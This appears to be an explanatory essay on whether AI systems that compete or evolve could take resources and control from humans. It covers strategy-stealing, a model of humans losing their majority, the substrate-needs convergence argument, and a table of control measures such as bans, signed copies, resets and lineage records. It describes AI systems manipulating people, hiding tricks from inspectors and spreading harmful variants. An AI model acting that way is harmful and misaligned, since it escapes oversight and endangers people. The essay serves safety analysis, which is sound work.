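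Even so, central control might be worse than the competition it would end. Bostrom warns that an oppressive singleton could be global and permanent. People can flee a bad government today, and its neighbours may outlast it, but a bad world government would have no neighbours. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, compares such control to the mythical Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. He adds that people who want central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, when they might get a stagnant or incompetent one. Kaczynski doubted that a united world would stay united.

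Robin Hanson is more comfortable with continued competition. According to an essay by Carlsmith, Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating AI systems as alien and of seeking too much control over the values that guide the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. Hanson argues that descendants have always held values their ancestors would have disliked. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy of uploads much like Bostrom's, where copying drives wages down to little more than the cost of running a mind. He expects the uploads to work very long hours but thinks most would still find life worth living.

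Hanson's point about descendants is a good reason not to treat every change in values as a loss, but it does not apply to Bostrom's future of unconscious programs, because that future would have no conscious descendants to enjoy their different values.

### Competing as hard as the ruthless

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued in 2012 that good values might need very little protection from competition. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising space at the same time from neighbouring stars. The Eudaimonians want to fill space with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do almost as well as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed first and create the happy lives later.

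Both civilisations would send out probes that build more probes at each star they reach. Every probe needs a huge library of technical information, so the Eudaimonians' instructions to create happy lives later might add only a billionth to its data. Data would be a small part of the probe's mass, so the extra instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Collisions with meteorites and differences in the distances between stars would affect their progress far more.

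The competition would eventually end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A tiny disadvantage might therefore not decide the outcome, as it would if the competition went on forever.

Hanson had written that a race to colonise space could use up the resources it was meant to capture. He agreed that Shulman's plan could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader objected that settlers might have to spend everything on defence. Shulman thought they could at least use their resources quickly, before attackers crossed the distances between stars. That reply is weaker on Earth, where rivals are much closer.

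In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) applies similar reasoning to AI. He assumes that whatever strategy a hostile AI system uses to gain influence over the future, people with similar resources can use a matching one. If so, people who start with 90% of the world's resources should keep about 90% of the influence. The name comes from a proof that in games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could copy it.

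Even if humans were hopeless at every job, they could still get what they want if capable AI systems worked for them. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents decide what it is for.

Christiano also lists ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that people may not know how to make a capable AI system pursue their goals. Humans need food and a habitable planet, so an enemy can threaten them in ways that would not work on machines. AI systems might also talk people out of their values, save and invest while people spend on themselves, or take risks that people would not.

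One of Christiano's readers devised a game that shows how caring about disaster can be a handicap. Player A values winning at 3, a win for B at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. Player B values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. A can also surrender, or pass the button to B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

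B would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Both players had the same moves, but B won because A would rather see B win than risk disaster.

### Competitors that will not bargain

Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch does not adequately separate two problems. One arises in arms races, where each country would rather have a smaller arsenal if the others did too, so all of them could gain from an agreement. He is fairly optimistic about such cases and hopes better technology will make agreements easier to keep.

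But an agreement cannot help with a competitor that wants growth for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such competitors locusts, a name he later regretted as insulting. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even just to make paper clips, would refuse. If burning galaxies gives an advantage, good agents cannot copy the winning strategy without destroying what they want.

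Good agents might also refuse to lie or steal, avoid methods that cause suffering, or stop to ask whether they are making a mistake. All of these could slow them down. But honesty can attract partners, and an agent that never stops to think may waste its resources, so the size of the overall handicap is unclear.

Carlsmith is not sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would probably be highly intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that can understand itself is conscious, they would also be conscious, and locusts could not produce Bostrom's uninhabited economy. Carlsmith is less hopeful about beauty, since missiles and factories work well without being especially beautiful. He concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, though the control this would take frightens him.

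### From 90% to half in 44 years

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the handicap. Suppose humans and the AI systems that serve them hold 90% of the world's resources, and other AI systems hold the rest. Humans' resources grow five percentage points a year more slowly, perhaps because humans pay for safety checks and leisure. If growth is continuous, the ratio of human resources to the others' after t years is

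9 × e^(−0.05t)

The two sides are equal when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(9)/0.05 ≈ 44 years. People might not feel that they were losing, because if their resources grew by 3% a year, they would have almost four times their starting amount when they lost their majority.

The time depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. It would take about 220 years if the difference were one percentage point, and only 11 if it were 20 points. Starting with 99% of resources instead of 90% would roughly double the original 44 years, to 92.

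The share humans keep also depends on how long they grow more slowly than their rivals. If they did so for ten years and then copied whatever made their rivals faster, they would keep about 85% of all resources. If growth stopped after 20 years because there was nothing left to claim, they would keep about 77%, as long as nobody took it from them. Shulman relies on a limit of this kind. But a rival that could seize property could do so before it owned half the world.

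Bostrom's taxes could also change the outcome. Suppose every government took 2.5% of the other AI systems' resources each year and gave it to humans, without otherwise affecting growth. If the two sides ever became equal, the tax would lower the other systems' growth by 2.5 points and raise humans' by 2.5, cancelling the five-point difference, so humans would always keep at least half. With a 1% tax, their share would eventually settle at 20%. If the other AI systems could all move to a country without the tax, humans would lose their majority after about 44 years, as they would if no country had the tax.

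The five-point difference is invented. It could even be negative if customers preferred to deal with AI systems they could trust, in which case humans' share would grow.

### The claim that self-sustaining AI must become lethal

Ellen, who helps run a research programme called AI Safety Camp, and his mentor, Landry, make the strongest claim that the process cannot be stopped. They call it substrate-needs convergence, a substrate being the material that something is made of. They argue that any AI able to maintain itself without people will eventually evolve to create conditions that kill humans, whatever goals it starts with. This would apply even to a single AI with no rivals, because selection would act among its parts. The argument has four premises:

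1. Hardware wears out, so a self-sustaining AI has to keep making new parts.
2. The parts and the code they contain will vary, and variants that help to preserve or spread themselves will become more common.
3. No control system can detect and correct all the harmful effects of these variants.
4. Machines need different conditions from humans and can survive in many conditions that would kill humans.

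Few people would dispute that hardware wears out, though Ellen does not expect a fully self-sustaining AI within the next few years. The claim about variation is easier to dispute, because computers can correct copying errors. Suppose each stored copy of an instruction has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted between checks. If the system keeps three copies and uses the majority version, the result can be wrong only if at least two copies are corrupted between the same checks. The chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, and the extra copies offer little protection against an attacker who can alter all of them.

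Ellen accepts that a system can repair stored data in this way, but says the method fails once the system learns from experience, because it no longer has a correct original to compare itself with. For example, whether the word "kill" in its output is an error depends on whether it is discussing a person or a bill in parliament.

A designer could respond by keeping the system's goals fixed and error-checked while letting its knowledge and tools change. Ellen thinks variants could still turn those tools to other uses. He compares them to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats approach the smell of cats, so that a cat eats the rat and becomes the parasite's next host. A very simple organism can thus exploit a much more intelligent one. But an advanced AI might be able to inspect and redesign itself, whereas a rat does not know that it has a parasite and cannot redesign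 its brain.

Ellen also says that anyone who denies that such an AI would evolve has to assume that no variant, out of an enormous number, ever gains an advantage. They don't have to assume that much, because a variant with a small advantage will still decline if inspections remove enough of its copies. The advantage also has to be heritable. If one chip happens to last longer than the others, the next chip won't inherit this if the factory builds both from the same design. For later chips to last longer too, someone or something would have to change the design, and could check for side effects before doing so.

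The claim about control is partly true, since no controller can predict everything. Ellen and Landry add that a controller would need another controller to correct its errors, and so on without end. But several controllers can check each other, and control does not always require prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. Ellen's best answer is that such control works only when the designer knows what to measure. A system could monitor oxygen and temperature for centuries and still miss a slow poison nobody thought to test for.

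One reader suggested that a culture of restraint among machines might protect humans, just as most Hindus in India have long refused to eat cows. Ellen replied that Hinduism is young by evolutionary standards, and that cows need much the same environment as people. He thinks nearly every machine would have to show restraint, because a small group that did not could keep growing. But the group could keep growing only if the other machines could not stop it.

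The last premise concerns the environment. Machines can do without oxygen, and making chips requires melting silicon at about 1,400°C, but machines need the right conditions only inside their buildings. Factories keep that heat inside furnaces, and most data centres are at temperatures people can work in. A weaker version of the premise is harder to dismiss. Machines that did not need people would lose little by polluting the air, so their own needs would not stop them.

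Ellen expects extinction to take at most a few hundred years. In support, he projects that if technology's energy use keeps growing as it has, its waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The world now uses about 20 terawatts. After 400 years of 3% annual growth, it would use more than 20 times the power the Earth absorbs from the Sun, but with 1% growth it would use less than a hundredth of what the Earth absorbs. These figures don't show how fast selection would act. One sceptic suggested that machines would correct errors so well that any effect might be too small to measure before the Sun died. Ellen says he can't calculate the actual rate.

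His argument is a good reason to test whether a self-maintaining system stays safe as it changes. To show that safety is impossible, he and Landry would need to prove that harmful variants must spread faster than any system could find and remove them.

### Which condition each proposal removes

A safety measure can stop selection by removing any one of Lewontin's three conditions. The table shows which condition each common proposal affects.

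| Proposal | Condition it affects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ban agents that copy themselves | Differences in reproduction that humans do not control | Selection by developers and customers |
| Run only approved, identical copies | Variation | Differences between approved models |
| Reset agents after each task | Heredity of what they learn during use | Heredity through weights and original instructions |
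| Make owners pay for harm | The fitness advantage of harmful traits | Selection for traits that courts do not notice |
| Keep lineage records | None directly | All three, but inspectors can see them |

The ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry supports, would keep AI systems domesticated. Cloud companies could help enforce it by requiring a person to take responsibility for any large model that runs on their machines. Such enforcement works best while capable models need expensive chips, and would become much harder if they could run on ordinary laptops.

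Approved copies are easier to check, because a developer can attach a digital signature to a model and a computer can refuse to run any file that does not match it. This would stop unauthorised changes, but also most of the useful modification on Hugging Face unless someone approved each new version. A narrower rule could require approval only for agents that can change their own code.

Resetting agents makes them less useful to users, because it erases what they have learned about customers' preferences along with their tricks. A company could let an agent keep notes about customers but discard any changes to the agent's instructions. Someone would still need to inspect the notes, since an agent could store a trick in them.

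Lineage records can make punishment more effective, though they do not remove any of the conditions for selection. Suppose, as in the earlier model of self-serving variants, that misbehaviour gains an agent 0.05 extra copies per round and has a 2% chance of detection. To stop the variant from spreading, each detection has to remove more than 2.5 copies, so deleting only the agent that was caught is not enough. If records showed which other agents had inherited the same altered prompt, the developer could delete two of those as well, and the variant would decline.

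The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 did not remove any of the conditions for natural selection. A pause means fewer generations per year, which gives people more time to put other measures in place.

National rules can also change which AI systems spread abroad, without a world government. If a large country makes every seller pay for the harm its AI systems do there, foreign developers who want customers in that country have to meet the same standard. Such a rule would have little effect on foreign armies, because they do not need customers.
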